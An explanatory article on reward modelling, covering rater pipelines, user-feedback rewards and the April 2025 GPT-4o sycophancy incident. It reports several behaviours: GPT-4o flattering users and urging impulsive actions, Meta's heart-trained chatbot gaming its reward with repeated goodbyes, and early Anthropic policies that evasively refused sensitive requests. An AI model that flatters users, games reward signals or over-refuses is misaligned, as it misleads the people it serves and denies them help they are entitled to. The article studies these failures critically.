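# Reward Modelling from Human and AI Preference Comparisons

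## Reward models and their place in training

A reward model is a neural network that reads a piece of AI output and returns one number, an estimate of how much people would like it. Developers train it on records of choices between two outputs, adjusting the network until the chosen output tends to get the higher number. They then use these numbers as the reward when they train a second system, usually a chatbot or an assistant. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all went through this kind of training.

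The second system is a language model. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. The text a user types in is the prompt, and the text the model writes back is the response. The model draws each token at random from a list of probabilities, so one prompt can lead to many different responses, some much more likely than others. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system acts and training makes the rewarded actions more frequent. A rule for choosing actions is called a policy, and here the policy is the language model under training. Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this setting is simpler than a game or a robot's world, because the whole response counts as one action with one reward and usually has no effect on which prompt comes next.

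### The three steps

The standard recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI used it to turn the text predictor GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows instructions.

Training from preferences begins with supervised fine-tuning. People write good responses to a set of prompts, and the model trains on them until it imitates their style. Afterwards it answers a question instead of, for example, continuing with five more questions. Imitation is limited because good examples are expensive and qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct response to imitate.

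The next step is to train the reward model. The fine-tuned model writes several responses to the same prompt, and raters (here, hired contractors) say which they prefer. Developers take a copy of a language model and replace its final layer, which produces next-token probabilities, with one that produces a single score. They then train this network on the raters' choices using the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that converts the difference between two responses' scores into the probability that a rater prefers one to the other.

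The last step is reinforcement learning. The policy writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, traditionally proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. No person looks at these responses, which matters because reinforcement learning needs far more scored outputs than people could mark by hand. Developers can also repeat the process by collecting comparisons on the improved policy's responses and fitting a new reward model to them, although Ouyang and colleagues took most of their comparisons from models they had fine-tuned but not yet trained with reinforcement learning. Their raters preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

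### The KL penalty

A reward model is reliable only on text that resembles the text its raters saw. If training pushes the policy hard enough towards high scores, it will sooner or later reach responses that score well and that no rater would have picked. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from its starting point. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, write the reward that the policy receives as

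$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response and $r$ the reward model's score. The fraction divides the probability that the policy now writes $y$ by the probability that the fine-tuned model gave it before reinforcement learning began. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the policy has become a hundred times likelier to write some response. The logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so that response loses 0.46 from its score. Averaged over everything the policy writes, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another, and the charge is known as the KL penalty. It has two uses, according to Stiennon and colleagues. It keeps responses close to those the reward model has seen, and it stops the policy from collapsing into one favourite way of answering.

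How much protection this gives depends heavily on $\beta$. The best possible policy under the penalty gives each response a probability proportional to the starting model's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$. If two responses were equally likely at the start and their scores differ by one point, the best policy writes the higher-scoring one 2.7 times as often with $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as often with $\beta = 0.1$. At the lower value, a one-point error by the reward model can largely determine which of the two responses users see.

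Developers cannot practically compute this best policy, because the rescaling involves a sum over every possible response, so they approximate it with reinforcement learning. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) instead rearranged the formula to find the scores that a policy implies. These are $\beta$ times the logarithm above, plus a term that cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), puts the implied scores into the same choice model and fits the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

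### Why people compare

Reward models are needed because nobody can write a formula for a good answer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple function that roughly captures the task tends to produce behaviour that maximises the function without completing the task. Text has the same problem. Researchers on summarisation had long relied on ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary. When Stiennon and colleagues optimised some summaries for ROUGE and others for a reward model, people judged those optimised for the reward model to be better.

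People could instead supply examples, as they do in supervised fine-tuning, but a person can recognise a good backflip by a one-legged robot without knowing how to steer the robot through one. Similarly, people often find it much easier to compare two candidate responses than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's textbook.

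Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons rather than absolute scores, such as marks out of ten, mainly because people gave comparisons more consistently. It is less clear whether comparisons also make a better training signal. The researchers tested this by fitting one reward model to comparisons and another to the true total reward of each clip. On the simulated robots, comparisons did much better, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size that a network had trouble predicting them. On Atari games, where the researchers had reduced every reward to its sign, neither model did consistently better.

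### From backflips to summaries

Learning from human rankings was already an established idea in 2017, when Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind made it work with deep neural networks and with little enough human time to be practical. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and marked which they preferred, or that the two were equal, or that they could not tell. A typical answer took three to five seconds. With 700 comparisons per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks, even though only the ordinary version had access to the true reward. Results were less consistent on seven Atari games, which took 5,500 comparisons each. The system learned a good deal on most of them and beat the ordinary method on some, but on Qbert it never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that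 game are hard to follow. The researchers also trained a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips, a behaviour for which no reward function existed, using 900 comparisons that they made in less than an hour.

When the researchers in these experiments collected all their comparisons at the start and none during training, the policy moved on to behaviour that the comparisons did not cover. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. This failure is why researchers go back to raters for new comparisons as the policy changes.

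Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to language, training models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They gathered 64,832 comparisons. In an earlier project, raters had liked summaries that the researchers did not, so this team gave raters detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their work. Raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only supervised fine-tuning. Part of the gain came from the policies having learned to write longer summaries. After a correction for length, which lowered the preference rate by about five percentage points, people still preferred the larger, 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries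 to the posters' about 65% of the time.

The procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people make the judgements, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when a language model makes some or all of them, usually under written instructions from people. The reward model fitting and the reinforcement learning can be identical in both.

### Preference rewards beside automatic checks

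For many tasks a developer needs no reward model, because an ordinary program can determine whether the response is correct. The program compares a number with the known answer, runs tests on a piece of code, or checks a formal proof line by line. Training on such scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A practitioner's handbook, *What Broke & Why* (2026), recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible. The check returns the same score every time, takes almost no compute, and is harder for a policy to exploit than a learned approximation.

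The balance shifted quickly from preference-based rewards toward rewards for checkable answers. Lambert describes Tülu 3, an open training recipe from 2024, as using about a million preference pairs and only about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. Most of the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, used problems with checkable answers, with preference-based reward models added in a final stage. Reinforcement learning has since grown much larger relative to initial training on text. For R1, it used about 5% as many GPU-hours (one processor running for one hour) as initial training, according to figures in Lambert's lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (2026). For Beam, an open model that the company Reflection built for coding, reasoning and agent work, the figure is more than 170%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that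 the reinforcement learning run used 10,500 processors for four weeks and included over 100 million attempts at tasks. These totals do not separate training on checkable outcomes from training on preferences. But Lambert describes the big runs as agents working in about a million training environments, so most of the growth has probably gone to tasks where some outcome can be tested.

Tools developed for learning from preferences are now sometimes used without them. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), on a model from the chip maker NVIDIA, uses DPO on image tasks with labels that record whether a response was correct, not whether someone preferred it. Practice on the KL penalty now varies. *SWE-Critix* (2026) keeps it while training a model to judge coding agents' work, with a reward of +1 when the verdict matches the test results and −1 otherwise. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron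 3.5 Super* (2026) reports five training runs without it. Dropping the penalty makes some sense when rewards come from tests, because a test result stays accurate however far the policy has drifted. The only remaining concern is lost variety.

Open-ended helpfulness, creative writing and much advice still depend on somebody's judgement, because no program can grade them. Many developers now express that judgement through rubrics. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes these as explicit criteria that an AI judge assesses one at a time and combines into a score, which makes the score depend heavily on the judge. A rubric still expresses the preferences of whoever wrote it. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) warn that rubric judges are often imprecise and that policies learn to exploit the ones that stay fixed. Their method changes the rubrics during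 training and uses no new human labels, but they still relied on people to evaluate the results. Human judges preferred the trained model's creative writing to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

DeepSeek has moved furthest from the classic recipe. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, for tasks that are hard to check, the company stopped using reward models that output only a number. The policy itself now judges responses using rubrics, and it learns to judge and answer together from "a minimal set of diverse human annotations".

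NVIDIA still runs a dedicated RLHF stage for some models. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the larger model, Super, goes through both RLVR and RLHF, while the smaller Lightning gets a lighter recipe that omits RLHF, among other things. The two stages overlap somewhat, since *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a single "verifiable" stage that covers chat and safety as well as maths and code. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes one of the company's RLHF stages in detail. Its data include HelpSteer3, a collection of preference judgements; votes from Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots; and some synthetic safety data. The reward model is a large language model that reads two responses to the same prompt, writes out the strengths and weaknesses of each, scores them for helpfulness and then ranks them. It compares every pair of the policy's responses to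 a prompt in this way.

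## Comparisons from paid raters

A row in a preference dataset usually holds a prompt, the response that a rater chose and the response that the rater rejected. "Chosen" means only better than the alternative. Lambert points out that a model can still learn from a pair in which both responses are correct or both are wrong. Developers have made quite different choices about who writes the prompts, which models answer them and what instructions the raters follow.

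### Comparisons, rankings and ratings

A rating gives a single response a mark, such as 4 out of 5. A comparison picks the better of two responses, and a ranking puts several in order. Most developers train on comparisons or rankings and keep any ratings as supplementary information, because marks are inconsistent and coarse, even though they are meant to show how good a response is and not just which one is better. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey of feedback formats, reports that some raters keep to the middle of the scale and that marks shift with the order in which responses appear. A rater can also give two responses 3 out of 5 and still prefer one of them.

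A comparison can also record strength of preference if the rater picks a point on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". An odd number of points allows a tie in the middle, while an even number forces a choice. A rater who sees no difference but has to choose will pick more or less at random, so developers need a way to handle close calls. According to *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), an audit of developers' published documents, OpenAI encouraged InstructGPT's raters to record ties and then left the tied pairs out of training. Anthropic discarded every comparison that a worker had marked with the weakest available preference. Meta's raters had to choose, and then said whether their choice was significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better/ unsure". *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its chatbot of that name, also reports that raters agreed more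 often on pairs that differed clearly.

It is unclear how much scores and written comments add to plain choices. The 2026 survey took HelpSteer3, NVIDIA's collection of preference judgements, and measured how much information each format gave about the raters' pooled preference. Plain choices gave most of the information, but the test favours them because its target was itself a preference. Written comments helped explain why raters disagreed, and the survey recommends them for narrower aims, such as finding the step where a chain of reasoning goes wrong.

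In a conversation, raters may judge only the last reply or each reply as it appears. If they judge each one, the conversation continues from the reply they chose, and a conversation with four replies can become four rows of data, each with everything said so far as its prompt. The person writing the messages then has to judge the replies too, because nobody else is there to choose in time. Lambert relays a question from John Schulman, who co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, about whether the same person should do both, since people may favour replies that agree with them. A separate judge avoids that problem but has to guess what the writer wanted.

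### InstructGPT's forty contractors

For InstructGPT, OpenAI mostly had different people write the prompts and compare the responses. Customers wrote 26,584 of the 33,207 prompts in the reward model's training set, and contractors wrote the rest. OpenAI needed the contractors' prompts at the start because few people were yet sending instructions to GPT-3. Customers typed their prompts into the Playground, a web page for trying out models, where a notice told them that OpenAI might train on what they entered. OpenAI removed near-duplicates and personal information and took no more than about 200 prompts from any one customer. Almost half of the customers' prompts asked for new text such as a story or an advertisement, about 12% were open questions and 11% asked for ideas. Around 96% of the data was in English.

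Ouyang and colleagues recruited about 40 contractors as judges through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, which supplies labelled data. Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked responses and wrote answers to delicate prompts. They also listed the topics and cultural groups about which they felt able to judge sensitive speech. The OpenAI researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings, and an average mark of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. They didn't apply these cutoffs strictly, but the test still favoured people who already judged much as they did. They kept the team small so that they could talk to everyone on it.

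Each contractor saw four to nine responses to a prompt and gave each response an overall mark from 1 to 7. They also answered yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction, would be inappropriate from a customer assistant, or denigrated a protected group. They then ranked all the responses from best to worst. A ranking of four responses gives six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine gives 36. These comparisons are far from independent, because a contractor who misunderstands the prompt can get every comparison wrong. When the researchers shuffled the comparisons together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted, fitting its training examples too closely and predicting new ones worse. Processing all the comparisons from one prompt together gave better results.

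To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most comparisons. A single judgement doesn't show whether another contractor would have chosen differently. The available evidence is the agreement rate, which is how often two raters choose the same response from the same pair. InstructGPT's contractors agreed 72.6% of the time, whereas random choices would agree 50% of the time. If every pair were equally difficult, each contractor would have picked the more popular response about 84% of the time, since 0.84² + 0.16² is roughly 0.73. In practice, contractors probably agreed almost unanimously on some pairs and split almost evenly on others, which the average doesn't show. Another group of contractors, hired without the screening test, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, so screening did not obviously make raters more consistent with each other.

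### What the guidelines told them

The best-known instructions to raters are still the ones OpenAI published. They define a good response as helpful, truthful and harmless, and explain each word with examples. "The president" in a request doesn't necessarily mean the American president. If a user asks why a politician went to prison and the politician never did, a good response corrects the premise instead of calling the matter unclear. If a request is confusing, a good response is a clarifying question.

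When these aims conflicted in the final evaluations, raters put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks. They could prefer a much more helpful response if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject was not a high-stakes one, such as medical advice or a loan application. For the training comparisons, however, OpenAI had told raters to put helpfulness to the user first, so the reward model was trained on different priorities from those used to assess the finished system. The researchers postponed deciding when a model should refuse, which they thought would depend on the application.

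Small instructions to raters can have visible effects. OpenAI asked raters to reward admissions of uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is why InstructGPT hedged so much. For example, when asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. The researchers also dropped a question about whether a response was "potentially harmful" because it made raters speculate too much about how somebody might later use the text.

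### Anthropic's crowdworkers

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a project in which Anthropic had the same workers write the messages and compare the replies. A worker typed a message, chose between two replies and continued the conversation from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Most of the data came from workers in the United States on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and the rest from Upwork.

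The researchers reviewed only the most productive workers, about 20 people who had supplied some 80% of the data up to that point. They read these workers' conversations and kept working with those who wrote with variety and sophistication, without filtering anyone by agreement with the researchers' own choices. They guessed that people who write well and hold interesting conversations also judge well. They also largely let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that diversity and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make the data as useful as a smaller dataset with closer checks, though a group of about 20 is small for this purpose.

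When Bai and colleagues later judged about 320 of the comparisons themselves, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, though they suspect that the sample was unrepresentative. The comparable figure in OpenAI's earlier summarisation project was 77%. InstructGPT's 72.6% is not quite the same measurement, because it compares contractors with one another. The workers' choices were still useful for training. The largest reward model was trained on them, yet it agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. This is possible because a model fitted to many thousands of choices can average out some of the individual mistakes.

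### Choosing the more harmful reply

Anthropic collected its data on harm separately, through red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Workers tried to get help with something like a bank robbery, or to provoke abusive language. At each turn they picked the *more harmful* of two replies, which let them push the model as far as it would go. In training, the reply they rejected counted as the better one.

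Each of these conversations continued from the worse reply, so after the opening exchange the data mostly compared bad replies with slightly less bad ones. As a result, policies that Anthropic trained early in the project were evasive. They gave the same exaggerated answers to anything remotely sensitive and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

Bai and colleagues trace this to the question they asked raters. In such data, a flat "I can't answer that" beats nearly every other reply, and it is easier to learn than being helpful. The data contained few examples of better replies, such as ones that explain what is wrong with the request and try to talk the user out of it, which the researchers called "hostage negotiation". In effect, training had gone too far on harmlessness and not far enough on helpfulness. As evidence, they show that the policy's scores on harmful prompts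 had reached the top of the range that the comparisons covered, while its scores on helpfulness prompts were still well within the range for those prompts.

The explanation is convincing, though the researchers did not test it directly. They eased the problem by using more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning, but did not change the red-teaming question. They recommended that others ask workers for the best reply instead. In early trials, however, workers who had to provoke harm and then pick the least harmful reply sometimes got confused and made mistakes.

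For its safety data, Meta also asked raters to choose the better response, and it discarded any pair in which they chose an unsafe response over a safe one. Both responses were unsafe in 35% of the remaining pairs. From these pairs, the reward model could learn which response was less bad, but it saw no example of a good one.

### Collecting comparisons in rounds

As in the Pong experiment, comparisons become less useful as the policy changes. Suppose the early pairs mostly compare a coherent answer with a rambling one. The reward model learns to give rambling answers lower scores, and the policy soon stops producing them. Its responses now differ in subtler ways, such as whether a date is right, and the old pairs contain little information about those differences.

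Developers therefore prefer on-policy data, which compares responses written by the current policy or a closely related one. Anthropic collected its helpfulness comparisons in three stages. The first 44,000 came from its initial model. Another 52,000 came from a system that drew several replies, usually 16, and used an early reward model to select among them. The last 22,000 came from policies trained with reinforcement learning, which the researchers replaced roughly once a week for about five weeks. They ran several versions at once because reinforcement learning makes a policy's replies less varied. Good replies are harder to tell apart than mediocre ones, and the final reward model's accuracy in predicting workers' choices fell from 74% on the first stage to 70% on the second and 67% on the third.

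In a controlled test, the researchers trained one policy using about 44,000 comparisons from the first stage alone and another using the same number drawn equally from all three stages. Workers clearly preferred the policy from the mixed data, so its advantage did not come from having more comparisons. The mixed data was more diverse as well as more recent, so variety might explain part of the advantage.

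Meta worked on a larger scale for Llama 2, collecting 1,418,091 comparisons in weekly batches, from conversations that averaged 3.9 turns. Raters wrote the prompts, and two variants of the model answered with different randomness settings. Meta gathered fresh comparisons on the latest version before each new round of tuning. It also kept public datasets of writing by people and other models in the training mixture, because they did no measurable harm. Old or borrowed comparisons therefore seem harmless to include, but insufficient on their own.

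For the next generation, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds. Raters compared responses from two different models and could then edit the one they preferred, so some prompts had three responses, ranked from best to worst as edited, chosen and rejected. Meta trained each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far but used only the latest batches for DPO, the method that fits the policy directly to comparisons. This makes sense because a reward model can learn general lessons from old pairs, whereas DPO changes the probabilities of the particular responses in the data, which helps less when the policy would no longer generate them.

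### The vendor market

Working in rounds requires a workforce that can start, stop and change direction quickly, and most developers hire one through a vendor. Lambert describes a typical smaller contract as costing about $500,000 and lasting six weeks. The buyer and vendor first agree on detailed instructions, and the vendor then delivers a batch every week. The buyer expects to discard more of the early batches, which serve partly to settle what it wants. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model. If the buyer's training system is not ready by then, raters keep comparing responses from a model that nobody has much confidence in, and the results become outdated.

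Vendors have limited numbers of good raters and give priority to large or famous customers. Buyers have to book work in mathematics and coding weeks ahead. Lambert writes that some vendors have delivered what they promised only after threats of legal or financial action. Standard contracts often forbid the buyer to publish the data. Lambert thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on comparisons that are never used in a final model.

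Prices are seldom public. The Interconnects newsletter post *Llama 2* estimated that Meta's preference data would have cost about $25 million at market rates, or roughly $18 for each of the 1.4 million comparisons. This is an outsider's estimate, so it gives only an order of magnitude.

The choice of vendor can also affect the data. When Meta bought example responses for supervised fine-tuning, it found that model performance varied markedly depending on the vendor. In NVIDIA's comparisons for HelpSteer3, raters from one vendor mostly said that one response was "better", while raters from another more often saw little difference. The researchers suspect that the first vendor had trained its raters, openly or not, to give firmer verdicts. The two groups also judged different prompts, so a difference in difficulty might explain the gap.

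### Expert raters

OpenAI generally told InstructGPT's contractors to skip items that needed expertise they lacked. Skipping such items works less well when users want help with university physics or a long program, and developers now look for raters with the relevant knowledge. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025, even though they had the strongest AI models to use as judges.

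HelpSteer3-Preference is the best public record of how this newer kind of collection works. More than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions worked on its 40,476 samples. Scale AI supplied raters for general prompts, science and code, and the company Translated supplied them for 13 non-English languages. Science raters needed a relevant degree, code raters needed software engineering experience, and language raters had to be fluent. The prompts came from two public collections of chatbot conversations. The responses came from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, so the data is off-policy for anyone training a different or newer model.

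Between three and five raters judged each sample independently. They used a six-point scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and gave a reason in a sentence or two. They could search the web to check facts but could not use AI tools. Under the guidelines, for example, code raters had to consider whether a program had enough comments, and language raters had to penalise replies in the wrong language. Raters also had to flag certain prompts and leave them unrated, including any that asked for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, so the dataset leaves out some of the questions on which expert judgement would matter most.

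NVIDIA then filtered the judgements by keeping the three answers for each sample that were closest together, averaging them and rounding the result. For example, if five raters answered 2, 2, 1, −1 and −3, the first three would be averaged to 1.67 and rounded to 2. The final label would mark the second response as better, without recording that two of the five raters preferred the first. NVIDIA dropped samples whose closest three answers spanned more than two points, and samples that any rater had marked as having no valid response.

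Wang and colleagues report a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89 for the annotations that remained after filtering. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 1 as perfect agreement, and the weighted version penalises larger disagreements more. The figure is very high, but it isn't comparable with InstructGPT's 72.6%. After the filtering, two remaining raters can differ over which response is better only if one answered −1 and the other +1, because any other pair of opposing answers lies more than two points apart. Wang and colleagues attribute the high figure partly to this filtering, and also to strict recruitment and quality control. The kappa is evidence that the published labels are consistent, but it can't be used to estimate how often experts disagree.

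### How little is public

Very little is known about the paid comparisons behind today's leading models. Chalkidis checked the published documents of six model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen) for answers to ten questions, including who the raters were, who chose the prompts and how much data there was. Chalkidis found detailed answers only for GPT, Claude and Llama, and those dated from 2022 and 2023. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 mentions additional comparison data without giving an amount. According to Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4, "data work platforms" manage the people who select preferred outputs. Of the six families, only Claude has a public set of comparisons, the roughly 160,000 that Anthropic released from its 2022 project.

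Commercial secrecy is an obvious reason for the companies' silence. Chalkidis suggests others: companies now write mostly about reasoning and new capabilities, their methods of collecting human judgements may not have changed enough to report, and text from AI models has replaced much of the human data. He also notes that journalists have reported large-scale outsourcing of this work, mainly to poorer countries, which the companies do not acknowledge in their technical documents.

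His audit stops in September 2025, and disclosure has not improved much since. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has been released with all of its human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it, and the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models is unknown. The 2026 reports that mention human judgements, such as DeepSeek's and NVIDIA's, give only partial details. Readers still have to extrapolate from projects that are three or four years old to estimate how many people now compare responses for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, what instructions they follow and how often they agree.

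## Comparisons and reactions from users of deployed products

Users of a chatbot or a code editor judge answers to their own questions, whereas paid raters mostly judge answers to other people's. It costs the developer almost nothing to record what users do next, such as click thumbs up or thumbs down, rewrite a paragraph, complain, or come back the next day. But users have no rating guidelines, so the developer has to guess what each action means.

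| What the product records | What the developer infers | What it becomes in training |
|---|---|---|
| A choice between two responses side by side | The chosen response is better | A comparison |
| A thumbs-up or thumbs-down | The user was satisfied or dissatisfied | A label of 1 or 0 for one response |
| An emoji reaction, or none | The response pleased the user, or didn't | A label of 1 or 0 for one response |
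| A request to regenerate the answer | The first answer fell short | A low score for it, or a weak comparison with the next one |
| An edit to the answer | The edited version is what the user wanted | A comparison, or an example to imitate |
| The user's next message | A complaint or correction means the answer failed | A score for the response or for each of its tokens |
| A return visit | The product was useful | A score for a conversation or a whole version of the model |

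### Turning actions into labels

Side-by-side choices need the least interpretation. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better, and image generators such as Midjourney offer several pictures for each prompt. Lambert writes that the image companies use these selections for RLHF, whereas some other products may use them only to compare models. The choices can provide almost no information, as when ChatGPT once showed Lambert two answers with very similar content.

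A thumbs-up is harder to use than a comparison, because there is no second response to the same prompt. The developer can train a network to predict the label, or use a method such as Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which makes liked responses more probable and disliked ones less so. But the user may have been reacting to an earlier reply, or the question may have been easy. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimated how much the lack of a second response matters. They took Anthropic's public comparisons, randomly discarded one response from each pair, and labelled the other 1 if the worker had chosen it and 0 if not. A reward model trained on these single responses was only 3% less accurate at predicting choices than one trained on the full pairs. However, the workers had seen both responses before choosing, so these labels were probably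 less noisy than real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Regenerating an answer produces two responses to the same prompt but doesn't show which is better, since a user who liked the first poem may still ask for another.

### Meta's Love reactions

In their main experiment, Han and colleagues at Meta used Love reactions, the hearts that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message by holding a finger on it. They argue for learning from users because paid raters follow guidelines written by researchers, and those guidelines may not reflect what ordinary users care about. They chose hearts because the meaning is clear and because hearts predicted return visits better than thumbs did. However, only about one message in a thousand gets a heart.

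The training set had a million messages, each with up to ten preceding turns of conversation. Messages were labelled 1 if the user had left a heart and 0 otherwise, and the researchers raised the share of messages with hearts to 10% to give the network enough examples of them. When they tested the reward model on later conversations, it scored a message with a heart higher than one without about 85% of the time.

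They also checked the reward model against ten past versions of the chatbot. For each version, they averaged the model's scores over responses to the same 10,000 prompts. They compared this average with the change in the rate of hearts in Meta's A/B test of that version, which gave different versions to randomly chosen groups of users. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. This is strong evidence that the score can predict how users will react to an ordinary update, but there were only ten updates, and Meta had not trained any of those versions to earn hearts.

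The researchers then trained a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters to earn hearts. They combined the new reward with existing rewards for helpfulness and safety, weighted 0.7 and 0.3, and produced three versions of the model. Each answered at least a million live prompts.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Responses containing "bye" |
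|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The aggressive version raised the number of hearts from about 1,000 to 1,280 per million prompts. The moderate version's gain is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to almost 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats prompts as independent, although one person may have sent many of them.

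The trained versions were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and the rate of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. They also learned to say goodbye, because users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn when a user's message was unclear. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The reward model was poor at telling factual responses from false ones and penalized some justified refusals, so the researchers considered it useful mainly for tone.

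Han and colleagues are generous in describing the 28% gain as coming "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", because the aggressive version's helpfulness score fell by 0.25. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of that size means raters would prefer the baseline's response about 56% of the time. The moderate version lost much less helpfulness, but its safety violations rose as much as the aggressive version's.

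### Who clicks

If satisfied and dissatisfied users click feedback buttons at different rates, the share of positive clicks will differ from the share of satisfied users. Suppose 10,000 people get an answer and 8,000 of them are satisfied. If 1% of the satisfied users click thumbs-up and 5% of the dissatisfied ones click thumbs-down, the developer receives 80 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down. Only 44% of the clicks are positive, although 80% of users were satisfied and everyone who clicked was honest. With a million users, the figure would still be 44%. The developer could correct it by dividing each count by its click rate, but would have to survey a random sample of users, including those who never click, to learn those rates.

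Comparing two versions of a model is safer as long as the click rates stay the same. If a new version satisfies 9,000 people instead of 8,000, there are 90 thumbs-up and 50 thumbs-down, and the positive share rises to 64%. But a new version can change who clicks. Suppose a warmer tone leaves satisfaction at 80% but makes satisfied users twice as likely to click. There are then 160 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down, or 62% positive, so the warmer version looks almost as good as the version that satisfied 1,000 more people. Meta's goodbyes probably worked similarly, by prompting hearts without improving the answers.

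### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them to please them. It also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The model told one user who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential, according to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

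The update combined several changes, meant partly to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users also came back to this version more often from day to day. Some expert testers had doubts. The team in charge of ChatGPT's tone said that the model felt off, and staff set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it gave the user data more weight than these concerns.

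The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

OpenAI states as fact that it added the reward, that test results were good, that testers had doubts, that it had no test for sycophancy, and that it decided to launch. It is more tentative about the cause. Its "early assessment" was that changes which had each looked beneficial may have combined to make the model sycophantic. It believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had likely amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the thumbs reward and with everything else unchanged,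 which would be the best test of the cause.

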